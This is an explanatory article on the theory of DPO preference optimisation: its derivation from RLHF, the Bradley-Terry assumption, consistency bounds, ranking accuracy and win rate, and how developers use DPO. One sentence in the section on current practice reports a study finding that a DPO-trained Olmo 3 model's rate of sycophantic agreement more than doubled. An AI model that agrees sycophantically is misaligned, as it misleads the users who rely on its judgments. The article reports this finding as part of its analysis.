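# Theoretical limits of DPO-style preference optimisation: inconsistency, aggregation and ground truth

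## What does DPO optimise, and what does it assume?

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons. Each training example is a prompt with two candidate responses and a label that marks one of them as better. Training makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one, using the loss function of an ordinary two-way classifier. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed DPO as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a separate scoring model to the comparisons and then train the language model to earn high scores from it. The paper shows that, under certain assumptions, the two methods have the same optimum.

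Theorists have since criticised DPO on three grounds: a lower loss may not mean that the model has better learned the intended ranking, DPO's formula for how people choose may be inaccurate, and DPO merges conflicting judgments from raters by a rule that nobody chose. How serious each criticism is depends partly on why raters disagree, since raters who misjudge a correct answer pose a different problem from raters who want different things. Each criticism targets a step in DPO's derivation, which is short enough to work through by hand with three responses.

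### Comparisons and the scores behind them

Developers collect comparisons because people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. But people do not always agree on which answer is better. Rafailov and colleagues asked volunteers to compare summaries of forum posts, and when one summary came from DPO and the other from RLHF, two people judging the same pair agreed only 65% of the time. Agreement rose to 87% in a lopsided match-up where one side won 17% of its comparisons.

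A dataset of such labels therefore records how often raters prefer one response to another. Let p(y over y') be the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers response y to response y' for a given prompt. If 73 of 100 raters choose A over B, then p(A over B) is about 0.73.

A reward model is a network, often a copy of the language model with one extra output layer, that assigns each response a single number, its reward r(y). Connecting those numbers to the labels takes a formula for how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

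p(y over y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, so equal rewards give a preference probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88, and no finite lead gives 1. The prediction depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding ten to every reward does not change it. Some papers also multiply this difference by the rater's sharpness, which measures how reliably the rater picks the response with the higher reward. It is impossible to tell from labels alone whether raters are sharp and the gap is small, or raters are careless and the gap is large. Setting the sharpness to 1 absorbs it into the scale of the rewards.

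Developers fit the reward model by choosing rewards that make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over the dataset.

### What RLHF maximises

With a reward model in hand, RLHF turns to the language model itself. Researchers call it a policy, π, because for any prompt it gives a probability π(y) to each possible response y. The reference policy, π₀, is the model before preference training, usually one that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

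(average reward of π's responses) − β × KL(π, π₀)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the responses that π produces, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. Beta (β) sets how strongly the objective penalises this movement. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only for responses like the ones in its training data, and because the policy can otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

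Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 2, 1 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and beta is 1. A model that stays at the reference has an average reward of 1 and no KL penalty, so its total is 1. A model that always answers A has a reward of 2 but a penalty of log 3, about 1.10, so its total is 0.90. Always giving the best answer therefore scores lower on the RLHF objective than staying at the reference. The policy with the highest total gives A a probability of about 0.67, B 0.24 and C 0.09. Its average reward is 1.58 and its penalty is 0.27, for a total of 1.31.

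Language allows too many possible responses to solve for the best policy directly. The standard approach uses a reinforcement learning algorithm, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), to repeatedly sample responses from the model, score them and adjust the weights. Rafailov and colleagues describe this stage as complex and often unstable, and they wanted to remove it.

### From the objective to the DPO loss

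Their route starts from a fact about the RLHF objective that was already known: its optimum has a formula. The objective is an average, over the policy's responses, of r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)). Writing r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β) lets the reward move inside the logarithm, and the quantity becomes

−β log( π(y) / [π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)] )

The bracket holds the reference probability, scaled up where the reward is high. Over all responses these products need not sum to one, so divide them by their sum, Z, to get a proper distribution q:

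q(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective now equals β log Z − β × KL(π, q). Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best policy is q. For the three responses, Z is (7.39 + 2.72 + 1)/3, or 3.70, and its logarithm is 1.31, the total for the best policy above. A smaller β gives the rewards more influence on the optimal policy. Its probabilities are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at β = 2, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at β = 0.5.

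Next comes the step that gives the paper its subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward:

r(y) = β log(q(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, beta times the log ratio of policy to reference probability. Anyone who has the two models can compute it. The second term is hopeless, because Z is a sum over every possible response. But Z is the same for all responses to one prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so it cancels:

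p(y over y') = σ( β log(q(y)/π₀(y)) − β log(q(y')/π₀(y')) )

This expresses the raters' choices in terms of two language models, with no reward model anywhere. Put a trainable policy π in place of the unknown q, ask for the π that makes the observed labels most probable, and the result is the DPO loss. For a pair with winner w and loser l, it is

−log σ( β log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β log(π(l)/π₀(l)) )

averaged over the dataset. It is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in the reward's place. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the swap costs no generality: every reward function equals the implicit reward of some policy, apart from a shift that depends only on the prompt. The shift is harmless for choosing among answers to one prompt. It does mean that implicit rewards for two different prompts are not on a common scale.

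### Recovering the optimal policy from labels

Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, and raters label a very large number of pairs according to the Bradley-Terry model. They prefer A to B with probability 0.73, B to C with probability 0.73, and A to C with probability 0.88. The DPO loss on each pair is smallest when the policy's predicted probability equals the observed frequency, so A's implicit reward must exceed B's by 1, and B's must exceed C's by 1. With a uniform reference and beta 1, A is then 2.72 times as likely as B, and B is 2.72 times as likely as C. Only the RLHF optimum has both ratios. It also fits the A–C pairs, because A is 7.39 times as likely as C, and 7.39/8.39 is 0.88.

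| Response | True reward | Reference policy | Policy at the DPO minimum | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| B | 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| C | 0 | 0.33 | 0.09 | −1.31 |

Each implicit reward is 1.31 below the true one because the β log Z term is lost. With equal numbers of each pair, the average loss is 0.69 at the reference policy and 0.51 at the minimum. Moving the policy further in the same direction raises the loss again. A policy with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 ranks the responses correctly but has a loss of 0.65, because it implies near-unanimous preferences where the raters were split.

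The gradient of the DPO loss pushes the winner of each label up and the loser down. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the strength of this push is proportional to the probability the policy currently gives to the opposite label. At the optimum, 73% of the A–B labels push A up with weight 0.27 and 27% push it down with weight 0.73, so the pushes cancel and training settles there. Rafailov and colleagues also found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

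The result does not depend on how many times raters saw each pair. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) showed in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that minimising the DPO loss, averaged over the raters' randomness, is equivalent to minimising a weighted sum of mismatches between true and predicted preference probabilities, where each pair's weight is its number of comparisons. If some policy in the class drives every mismatch to zero, the weights make no difference, so collecting ten times as many A–C labels as A–B labels would still give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

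The reference policy does affect the result. Suppose the model had started at 0.1 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.1 for C. The same rewards and beta now lead to 0.25, 0.72 and 0.03, so A has gained but the model still mostly answers B. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue from such cases in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the two methods are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum already ranks every labelled pair as the raters do. That condition seems too strong. The cancellation works for any reference that gives every response some probability, and with Bradley-Terry frequencies and an unrestricted policy, RLHF also ends at 0.25, 0.72 and 0.03. They are right, however, that both methods fit a change relative to the reference, so a bad enough starting model or a large enough beta leaves the worse answer more likely.

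In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference policy, even when PPO had access to the true reward. Both methods have the same objective, so the gap measures how well each one optimises it. On forum summaries, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's output to the human-written summary about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

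### The assumptions

The derivation used five assumptions on the way from labels to policy.

1. One reward function stands behind everybody's labels. If raters want different things, the loss blends their wishes into a single ordering, by a rule close to the Borda count of voting theory.
2. Preference probabilities have the Bradley-Terry form. If p(A over C) in the example were 0.73 instead of 0.88, no three rewards could reproduce all three probabilities, and DPO would return a compromise among them.
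3. The policy class can express any distribution over responses. If the network cannot represent q, the formula for the optimum no longer describes the best model within reach, and DPO and RLHF can end in different places.
4. The comparisons cover the responses. If no pair included C, the loss would fix the ratio of A to B and leave C's share to accident.
5. The loss tracks the target. If training stops short of the exact minimum, or the model cannot reach it, a lower loss need not mean a better ranking.

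RLHF shares the first two assumptions, because its reward model learns from the same labels through the same logistic formula. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports that real preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model. Majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different quality decides each comparison, and raters differ in ways that pairwise labels cannot reveal.

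The expressiveness assumption is easy to overlook because Rafailov and colleagues mention it in passing in an appendix, where they take the maximum over "a general non-parametric policy class". Gopalan and colleagues explain that this means a table with a free entry for every prompt and response. A real network has far fewer parameters than such a table has entries, so changing its probability for one response also changes others.

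DPO also needs broader data coverage than RLHF, at least when it learns from a fixed dataset. Raheja and Pochhi cite a theorem by Song and colleagues showing that methods that learn from a fixed set of comparisons need data covering whatever any policy might produce, while reinforcement learning, which generates its own samples during training, needs coverage only of what the optimal policy produces.

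### Where developers use DPO now

Developers use DPO at several points in training. In some pipelines it directly follows supervised fine-tuning on example answers. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes this order for a family of Japanese models, and *Jais 2* (2026) does so for Arabic ones. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) limits DPO to writing, instruction following and safety, with beta at 0.1 and more than 100,000 preference pairs. Other developers run DPO before reinforcement learning, as preparation that takes little compute. *Thomson* (2026) describes two such stages, and *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, treats DPO as a way to raise capability once imitating a stronger model's answers has stopped helping.

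Still others run DPO after reinforcement learning. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), supervised tuning and DPO can over-constrain a model and hurt its reasoning, coding and mathematics, so Meta used DPO only for a light final pass over corner cases. Mistral's *Ministral 3* (2026) also applies DPO last to its reasoning models, using an online variant that draws new pairs from the current model during training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports the clearest gains, with the preference stage raising the 70-billion-parameter model's average on the developers' own test suite from 55.3% to 61.2%. That run combined DPO on a fixed dataset with the online variant, because the online variant alone had produced short, brittle answers at that size.

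Most of these recipes, including those for Apertus, Jais, Index and Ministral, use an automated judge or reward model to decide which response wins. Half of Olmo 3's pairs had no judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes how the developers took 125,000 answers from a 32-billion-parameter model as winners and answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter model as losers. The same study found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO.

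Labels of this kind fit the derivation poorly. A single judge removes disagreement between raters, but DPO then fits that judge's reward. When a pair sets a strong model against a weak one, or the best-scoring of many responses against the worst, as in Apertus, the winner is fixed by construction, as if p(y over y') were 1. The Bradley-Terry model reaches 1 only at an infinite difference in reward, so the loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap widens. This stops only when the training schedule ends, after a single pass through the data in both Apertus and Index. Mistral's engineers instead counted each pair in both directions, weighted by the reward model's probability for each verdict, which restores the split votes that the derivation relies on.

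## Does a lower DPO loss guarantee a better ranking?

Training lowers the DPO loss, and developers hope this also improves how the model ranks responses. In 2026, one paper proved that a low enough loss guarantees a good ranking, and another proved that it guarantees nothing about the ranking. Both proofs are sound, and their results are compatible because they measure the loss against different baselines.

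### Ranking error, surrogate loss and consistency

The ranking error of a scoring function, such as DPO's implicit reward, is the share of raters' labels that its ordering contradicts. If 70 of 100 raters prefer A to B, putting A first contradicts 30% of the labels and putting B first contradicts 70%. No ordering gets below 30%, so the more useful quantity is regret, the error above the lowest achievable. Here regret is 0 with A first and 40 percentage points with B first.

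Ranking error changes only when two responses swap places, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot minimise it directly. Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, a smooth function that is large when the ordering is wrong. DPO uses the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−u)), where u is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's. This loss is 0.13 at u = 2, 0.69 at u = 0, and 2.13 at u = −2.

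A surrogate is Bayes consistent if minimising it over all functions also minimises the ranking error. A real network can represent only some functions, so theorists also study H-consistency, which is the same kind of guarantee for a restricted class of models H, measured against the best model in H. They usually state it as a bound:

ranking regret ≤ Γ(excess loss)

The excess loss is the loss above the lowest that the class can reach. Γ is a fixed function, and the bound is useful only if Γ is small when the excess loss is small. *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) describes such bounds as more informative than Bayes consistency because they apply to the class in use and at any level of loss, not only in the limit. Both sides of the full bound also include a correction called the minimizability gap, which is the difference between the lowest loss a single model in the class can achieve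 on all pairs together and the lowest loss the class could achieve with a separate model for each pair. Training cannot reduce this gap, though it is zero when there is only one pair.

### The favourable result

In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) let the predictor be any function that takes two responses and returns a number, positive if the first should win. If 70% of raters prefer the first response, the logistic loss is lowest when this number is the log-odds, log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This is positive, so the ordering is right. The same holds for every other pair, so a function that minimises the loss also minimises the ranking error. They acknowledge that this argument is standard in classification theory.

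A trained model only comes near the minimum, so they also bounded the cost of stopping short:

accuracy shortfall ≤ √(2 × excess loss)

To prove the bound, suppose the predictor gives A a winning probability of q when the true preference probability is p. The excess loss on that pair is the KL divergence between the two, and by Pinsker's inequality, |p − q| is at most the square root of half that divergence. If the predictor orders the pair wrongly, p and q lie on opposite sides of 0.5, so the shortfall, |2p − 1|, is at most 2|p − q|. Combining the two inequalities gives the bound for one pair, and it also holds on average over pairs because the square root is concave.

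An excess loss of 0.005 therefore means an accuracy shortfall of at most 10 percentage points, and 0.02 means at most 20. The bound is often loose. In the earlier example with a uniform reference over A, B and C, the untrained policy has an excess loss of 0.18, which gives a bound of about 60 points, but the actual shortfall is 28. The overconfident policy with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 has an excess loss of 0.14 and no shortfall.

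Wills and colleagues define accuracy as how often the policy has raised the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, compared with the reference policy. If the reference policy heavily favours the worse response, the policy at the DPO optimum can have the highest possible accuracy and still give the worse response far more often than the better one. Accuracy can also improve while both responses in a pair become less likely, if a third response gains the probability they lose. Wills and colleagues do not present accuracy as a measure of the quality of the generated text.

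### One score per response

The functions in this theorem include many that DPO cannot produce. The predictor may give each pair a number of its own, whereas DPO computes each pair's number from two scores. (For this mismatch Wills and colleagues define a measure, triangle-curl, which is zero exactly when the Bradley-Terry model holds.)

*On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* (Duchi, Mackey and Jordan, 2010) examined whether score-based losses are consistent for tasks such as web search, where a system learns to order results from partial and conflicting preferences. Finding the ordering with the lowest error is NP-hard in general, so a convex loss that a computer can minimise efficiently cannot be consistent in every case unless P = NP. The paper also showed that the usual convex pairwise losses are inconsistent even in low-noise settings, where the majority preferences form a clear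 order and reinforce one another.

The label frequencies from one of their proofs show what goes wrong. Out of 100 labels, 25 prefer A to B, one prefers B to C, 50 prefer A to C and 24 prefer C to A. The order A, B, C contradicts 24 labels, the fewest possible. But the logistic loss is lowest when A scores 0, C scores −0.79 and B scores −3.26, which ranks C above B and contradicts 25 labels. B lost all 25 of its comparisons with A, and minimising the loss lowers B's score to fit them, even though this contradicts its single comparison with C. The resulting order contradicts only one more label in 100 than the best order, but more training would not fix it because the error occurs at the exact minimum of the loss.

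*The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (2012), a longer version of this work, reports that tractable consistent losses exist when the data contain complete preferences over the items. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (2025) reports that with three or more items and one comparison per training example, no convex surrogate is consistent. Consistency becomes possible if each example aggregates at least as many comparisons as there are items. Most preference datasets for language models contain isolated pairs.

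### Mohri and Zhong's negative theorem

Real networks are more restricted still, and *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) examines what H-consistency can guarantee for them. Its negative theorem has three conditions. The class H must be able to rank any given pair correctly. It must contain the zero function, which scores every response 0. And for any ε > 0, some prompt must have two distinct responses that every model in H scores within ε of each other. Near-synonyms are the natural example. The paper calls this last condition equicontinuity, although it is weaker than the usual definition.

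The proof uses a dataset with a single pair, and it goes as follows.

1. All raters prefer y' to y, so p(y' over y) = 1.
2. The pair is one that no model in H separates by more than ε. Let ε be 0.01 and beta be 1.
3. Some model in H ranks the pair correctly, so the lowest ranking error in the class is 0.
4. The zero function scores the two responses equally. The paper counts a tie as a prediction that the first-listed response wins. That is y, so the zero function's ranking error is 1.
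5. The zero function's loss is log 2, or 0.693. The best any model in H can do is to put y' ahead by 0.01, for a loss of 0.688. The excess loss of the zero function is thus at most 0.005.
6. An H-consistency bound would have to satisfy 1 ≤ Γ(0.005). A smaller ε makes the excess loss smaller while the ranking error stays at 1, so if Γ is continuous at zero, Γ(0) is at least 1. Γ never decreases, so it is at least 1 everywhere.

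Ranking regret cannot exceed 1, so a bound with such a Γ gives no information. In DPO the zero function is the untrained policy, since the implicit reward is zero wherever the policy equals the reference. The theorem therefore describes an untrained policy that gets its only pair wrong even though its loss is almost the lowest in its class.

The result does not depend on the tie convention. Since H can rank any pair in either order, it also contains a model that puts y strictly ahead of y', by less than 0.01. That model's excess loss is at most 0.01, and its ranking error is 1 under any convention. *Ranking with Abstention* (2023) reached a similar result earlier for bipartite ranking, where the task is to place good items above bad ones. There Γ must be at least one half, again because items can be so close together that the gap between their scores approaches zero.

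### Why the two theorems are compatible

The single pair above satisfies both theorems, and working out the numbers for its untrained policy shows why.

| | Wills and colleagues | Mohri and Zhong |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Best of all functions | Best model in H |
| Lowest loss at the baseline | 0 | 0.688 |
| Excess loss of the untrained policy | 0.693 | 0.005 |
| Largest regret that the theorem allows | 1 (the formula gives 1.18) | 1 |

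The untrained policy's loss is far above the minimum over all functions, so the square-root bound correctly allows a large error. Its loss is close to the minimum over the class, though, because every model in the class has a high loss on this pair. Some models in the class order the pair correctly, but none does so confidently, and the logistic loss is low only for confident predictions.

If the logistic loss is zero, the ranking error is also zero. Any label that the model contradicts or ties has a loss of at least log 2, so the ranking error is at most the average loss divided by log 2. A loss of 0.07, for example, means an error of at most about 10%. Later proofs in Mohri and Zhong's paper use an inequality of this kind, but its abstract states that minimising the surrogate loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. That is false for the logistic loss and goes further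 than the paper's theorem, which concerns the excess loss over the best model in the class. That excess can shrink to zero while the loss itself stays near 0.69.

The simple inequality helps less when raters disagree. On a pair that splits 70 to 30, the loss cannot fall below 0.61, so the bound on the error cannot fall below 0.61/0.69 = 0.88, which is too high to be useful. Any guarantee then has to use the excess loss over some baseline, so the choice of baseline matters.

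The negative theorem applies less clearly to language models than Mohri and Zhong suggest. They argue that networks compute continuous functions and so give nearly identical responses nearly identical scores. This is true of any one network, but the theorem's condition must hold for all networks in the class at once. It fails if scores can grow without limit, because scaling up a network that separates two synonyms by 0.001 eventually yields one that separates them by 10. Mohri and Zhong assume this kind of scaling elsewhere in the paper. The theorem is better read as a statement about models with a limited range of scores. Much DPO training probably produces such models, since developers often train briefly and sometimes adjust only a small add-on to the network.

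### Margins as a repair

Since the trouble comes from scores that lie too close together, Mohri and Zhong first consider a class in which every model separates every pair by at least a margin γ. They score a response by log(π(y)/π₀(y)) and put beta into the loss, so a margin of γ in their scores is a gap of β × γ in implicit reward. Apart from the minimizability gaps, their bound for DPO is

ranking regret ≤ excess loss / (βγ)

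The 70–30 pair shows where the coefficient comes from. With β and γ equal to 1, a model with the wrong order has u at −1 or below, and its average loss is at least 1.01. A model with the right order and u = 1 has a loss of 0.61. The wrong order therefore adds at least 0.4 to the loss. The regret is also 0.4, which matches a coefficient 1/(βγ) of 1. At a β of 0.1, which some developers use, the coefficient is 10 and the guarantee is ten times weaker.

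A hard margin is impractical for models whose scores vary continuously with the prompt. If a prompt changes gradually from requesting a short answer to requesting a detailed one, while the two candidate responses stay the same, the model should switch its preference at some point. The gap between the two scores must then pass through zero, which violates the margin. Only models that never change their preference between two responses, or whose scores jump, as those of decision trees do, can satisfy the margin everywhere.

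Because text is made of discrete tokens and datasets are finite, consistency can also be recovered another way. Mohri and Zhong prove that it returns if the dataset has finitely many pairs, all raters agree on each one, some setting of the network orders every pair correctly, and the network can scale up its outputs indefinitely. Scaling then widens every gap without limit, driving both the loss and the ranking error to zero. The ranking error is at most the loss divided by log 2, so on 1,000 equally weighted pairs, a loss below 0.00069 means that every pair is ordered correctly.

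However, the theorem requires unanimous labels, which rule out the disagreement that the Bradley-Terry model is meant to describe, and it covers only the pairs in the data. Indefinite scaling also causes problems. Yang and colleagues cite an analysis by Fisch and colleagues in which DPO's implicit rewards drift towards infinity and the policy eventually gives even the preferred responses almost no probability.

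Mohri and Zhong's practical proposal is a soft margin. A margin-shifted loss replaces u by u − γ (with beta at 1), so a correctly ordered pair still incurs a noticeable loss until its gap is comfortably larger than γ. Their bound for it is

ranking regret ≤ (excess shifted loss) / log(1 + exp(βγ)) + leftover gap

The leftover gap is an average over pairs. For each pair, it is the lowest shifted loss that the class can reach, divided by the same logarithm, minus the lowest ranking error. The gap remains even if training is perfect, so whether the bound is useful depends on the gap's size.

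For the 70–30 pair with beta and γ equal to 1 and no limit on the scores, the shifted loss is 0.7 × log(1 + exp(1 − u)) + 0.3 × log(1 + exp(1 + u)), where u is A's lead over B. Its minimum is 1.105, at u = 1.43. Dividing by log(1 + e), or 1.313, gives 0.84, and subtracting the unavoidable error of 0.30 leaves a gap of 0.54. This is more than 0.4, the largest regret the pair allows, so the bound is uninformative even at the exact optimum, where the model ranks the pair correctly and has no regret. A larger margin γ shrinks the gap slowly, to 0.39 at γ = 5 and towards 0.30 as γ grows without limit. The gap vanishes only if the raters are unanimous and the scores unlimited.

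A soft margin does not solve the problem with the single near-synonym pair either. The shifted loss is continuous, like the original, so the untrained policy's loss is again very close to the lowest in the class. The bound still holds only because the leftover gap on that pair is about 0.99. The paper's proofs show that hard margins are sufficient for consistency and that soft margins give a bound with a leftover gap, but not that margins are necessary, as the paper claims. The ordinary DPO loss satisfies a bound of the same form, with a leftover gap of 0.58 on the 70–30 pair, compared with 0.54 for the soft-margin loss. Duchi and colleagues had also shown, for three items and low noise, that convex losses with margins can give the wrong order at their minimum.

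### Structure-aware DPO

A uniform margin requires the same separation between two paraphrases as between a good answer and a dangerous one. Mohri and Zhong therefore scale the margin by how different the responses are. Their structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) minimises −log σ(u − τd), where d is the distance between the two responses and τ sets the strength of the margin. In their main experiments, d is one minus the cosine similarity of the responses' embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning, and for code they suggest edit distance. The accompanying theorem covers a version that also divides each pair's loss by a factor that depends on the pair's margin. SA-DPO omits this factor.

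The first experiment fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 100 artificial pairs of near-identical answers. Standard DPO stalled at a loss of 0.17, while SA-DPO reached 0.003. Standard DPO has no margin, which contradicts the paper's explanation that DPO creates a preference to satisfy one. The paper's own measurements also show that SA-DPO ended with a larger gap between the paired answers, about 6.3 against 1.7 for standard DPO. For two answers that mean the same thing, a larger gap is, if anything, worse. Subtracting a margin always increases the push to separate a pair, so SA-DPO pushes synonyms apart less than a uniform margin would, but more than standard DPO does.

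A second test trained a deliberately small add-on to the model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. The final ranking accuracy was 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for a squared loss and 99.7% for a cubic one. This matches the theory's prediction that, when a model's range is limited, losses that grow faster for badly ranked pairs satisfy a margin more easily. The dataset's labels are debatable, so near-perfect agreement with them probably means that the model memorised its training pairs, including the mislabelled ones.

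The results on ordinary preference data, shown in the table below, are more informative. Each figure is the average ranking accuracy over five runs. SimPO is a variant of DPO with a fixed margin and no reference policy. Pairs are "distinct" if their distance is above the median and "ambiguous" if it is below.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
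| UltraFeedback, ambiguous | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, distinct | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| DPO-Mix-7k, ambiguous | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

SA-DPO gains about two points on most splits and 11 on the hardest pairs, where the theory predicts trouble. On 200 prompts held out from training, an automatic judge preferred its answers to standard DPO's 58.5% of the time, about two and a half standard errors above an even split. These are real improvements, but DPO without any margin still ranked reasonably well despite having no worst-case guarantee, ordering roughly three quarters of the pairs correctly.

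### How trained models ranked their data

An earlier experiment found much worse ranking accuracy, mainly because it used a stricter definition of ranking. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) counted a pair as correct only if the policy itself made the better response more likely, regardless of the reference policy's probabilities. They argued that this measure matters more in practice because users see samples from the policy, not its ratio to the reference.

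Perfect training would not always achieve this. Under the Bradley-Terry model the optimum of both DPO and RLHF satisfies

π(w)/π(l) = π₀(w)/π₀(l) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

where p is p(w over l). Chen and colleagues used this formula to calculate what four models of 7 billion parameters, some trained with DPO and some with RLHF, could have achieved on a set of comparisons called AlpacaFarm. Depending on the model, the median over a range of beta values was 93% to 99%. The models managed 40% to 42%. Part of the reason is length, since the better response is usually the longer one and long texts are less probable. After dividing log-probabilities by length, the models reached 53% or 54%, against achievable medians between 73% and 98%.

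Part of the gap may come from ordinary failure to generalise rather than from DPO's loss, because nobody outside the developers knew whether some of the models had trained on similar data. The models are also small and date from 2023 and early 2024. The paper's training runs are cleaner evidence. When Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, the loss fell steadily, yet at the point of lowest validation loss DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy had ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in loss came from widening the margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

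Chen and colleagues also derived how low the loss must go to correct a misranked pair. If the reference makes the worse response exp(c) times as likely as the better one, the policy ranks the pair correctly only when the DPO loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). For example, if the reference gives the better response, A, a probability of 0.1 and the worse response, B, 0.8, the threshold at a beta of 1 is 0.12. The loss starts at 0.69, and any lower value means that the policy has moved in the right direction. Between 0.69 and 0.12, the policy is therefore correct by Wills and colleagues' definition, but it still ranks B above A, which Chen and colleagues count as wrong. The threshold can be far lower for long responses. If the reference's log-probability for the worse of two long answers is 50 higher than for the better one, the loss must fall to 0.007 even at a beta of 0.1.

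Yang and colleagues call the region in between an undesirable solution space, and note that the gradient weakens as the policy crosses it. In the example with A and B, the gradient weight on each label that prefers A falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.11 by the time A catches up. But split votes would stop the policy before that point anyway. If 73% of raters prefer A, the loss on a label for A is 0.31 at the DPO optimum, still well above the threshold.

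### Loss and win rate

Both definitions of ranking accuracy concern existing responses, but users receive new ones. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, therefore argue that the proper measure is the win rate, the chance that a rater prefers the model's response to a competitor's. They call an objective win-rate consistent if its optimum has the highest possible win rate, and say it has win-rate correspondence if every improvement in the objective improves the win rate. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so it is win-rate consistent once we allow for the penalty for moving away from the reference model. However, it lacks win-rate correspondence, so a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher win rate.

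A lower DPO loss does not guarantee a better ranking, partly because a fixed dataset covers only some responses. Suppose that raters compared only A with B, and that the reference policy is uniform over A, B and C. A policy that answers A with probability 0.15, B with 0.05 and C with 0.80 has a DPO loss of 0.58, which is almost exactly the minimum and well below the untrained policy's 0.69. Yet its win rate against the untrained policy is 37%, below the 50% that the untrained policy would score against itself. This can happen because the loss does not constrain the probability of C, the worst answer. The policy has also moved further from the reference, so the RLHF objective is worse too.

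A lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher win rate, even when the training data cover every pair. The overconfident policy has a higher loss than the DPO optimum, but it beats the reference 68% of the time, compared with 62% for the optimum. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces the raters' split votes, but the model would win most often by always answering A. Zhang and Ranganath show that the mismatch persists even if training draws fresh pairs from the current model at every step.

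Chen and colleagues had seen this happen during training. As their 2.8-billion-parameter model moved away from the reference, its ranking accuracy and its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, at first rose together. Later the win rate fell while the ranking accuracy kept rising. The loss on held-out data was still falling, whereas ordinary overfitting would have made it rise. They suspect that pushing the gaps too far damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. Their finding also explains why some developers stop DPO after one pass through the data, and why Zhang and Ranganath advise choosing among saved versions of a model by win rate instead of loss.

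An objective with win-rate correspondence is not necessarily better in practice. Zhang and Ranganath trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several methods that optimise win rate directly, including RLHF, and the results fell well short of what the methods' optima implied. In one comparison they replaced RLHF's learned reward model with the judge that would later grade the outputs, which should have helped, but the win rate was lower on both datasets at every value of beta. On HH-RLHF at the smallest beta, it was 42%, against 70% with the learned reward model. They attribute such shortfalls to the difficulty of the reinforcement learning.

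## Can DPO fail when a true reward exists?

Suppose all raters judge by the same reward, their labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, they label every pair an unlimited number of times, and training finds the exact minimum of the loss. DPO then recovers the RLHF optimum if the policy can express any distribution over responses. Otherwise, DPO may leave the model with a lower average reward than it had before training.

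### The nearest reward that the policy can express

Every policy has an implicit reward, so the class of policies determines which implicit rewards are possible. An unrestricted class allows every reward. But the implicit rewards of a network with d parameters lie on a surface of at most d dimensions, in a space with one dimension for each prompt-response pair, so the true reward will usually lie off that surface.

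Gopalan and colleagues showed that DPO then returns the policy whose implicit reward is nearest to the true one, where the distance is

sum over pairs of n(y, y') × KL( true p(y over y'), predicted p(y over y') )

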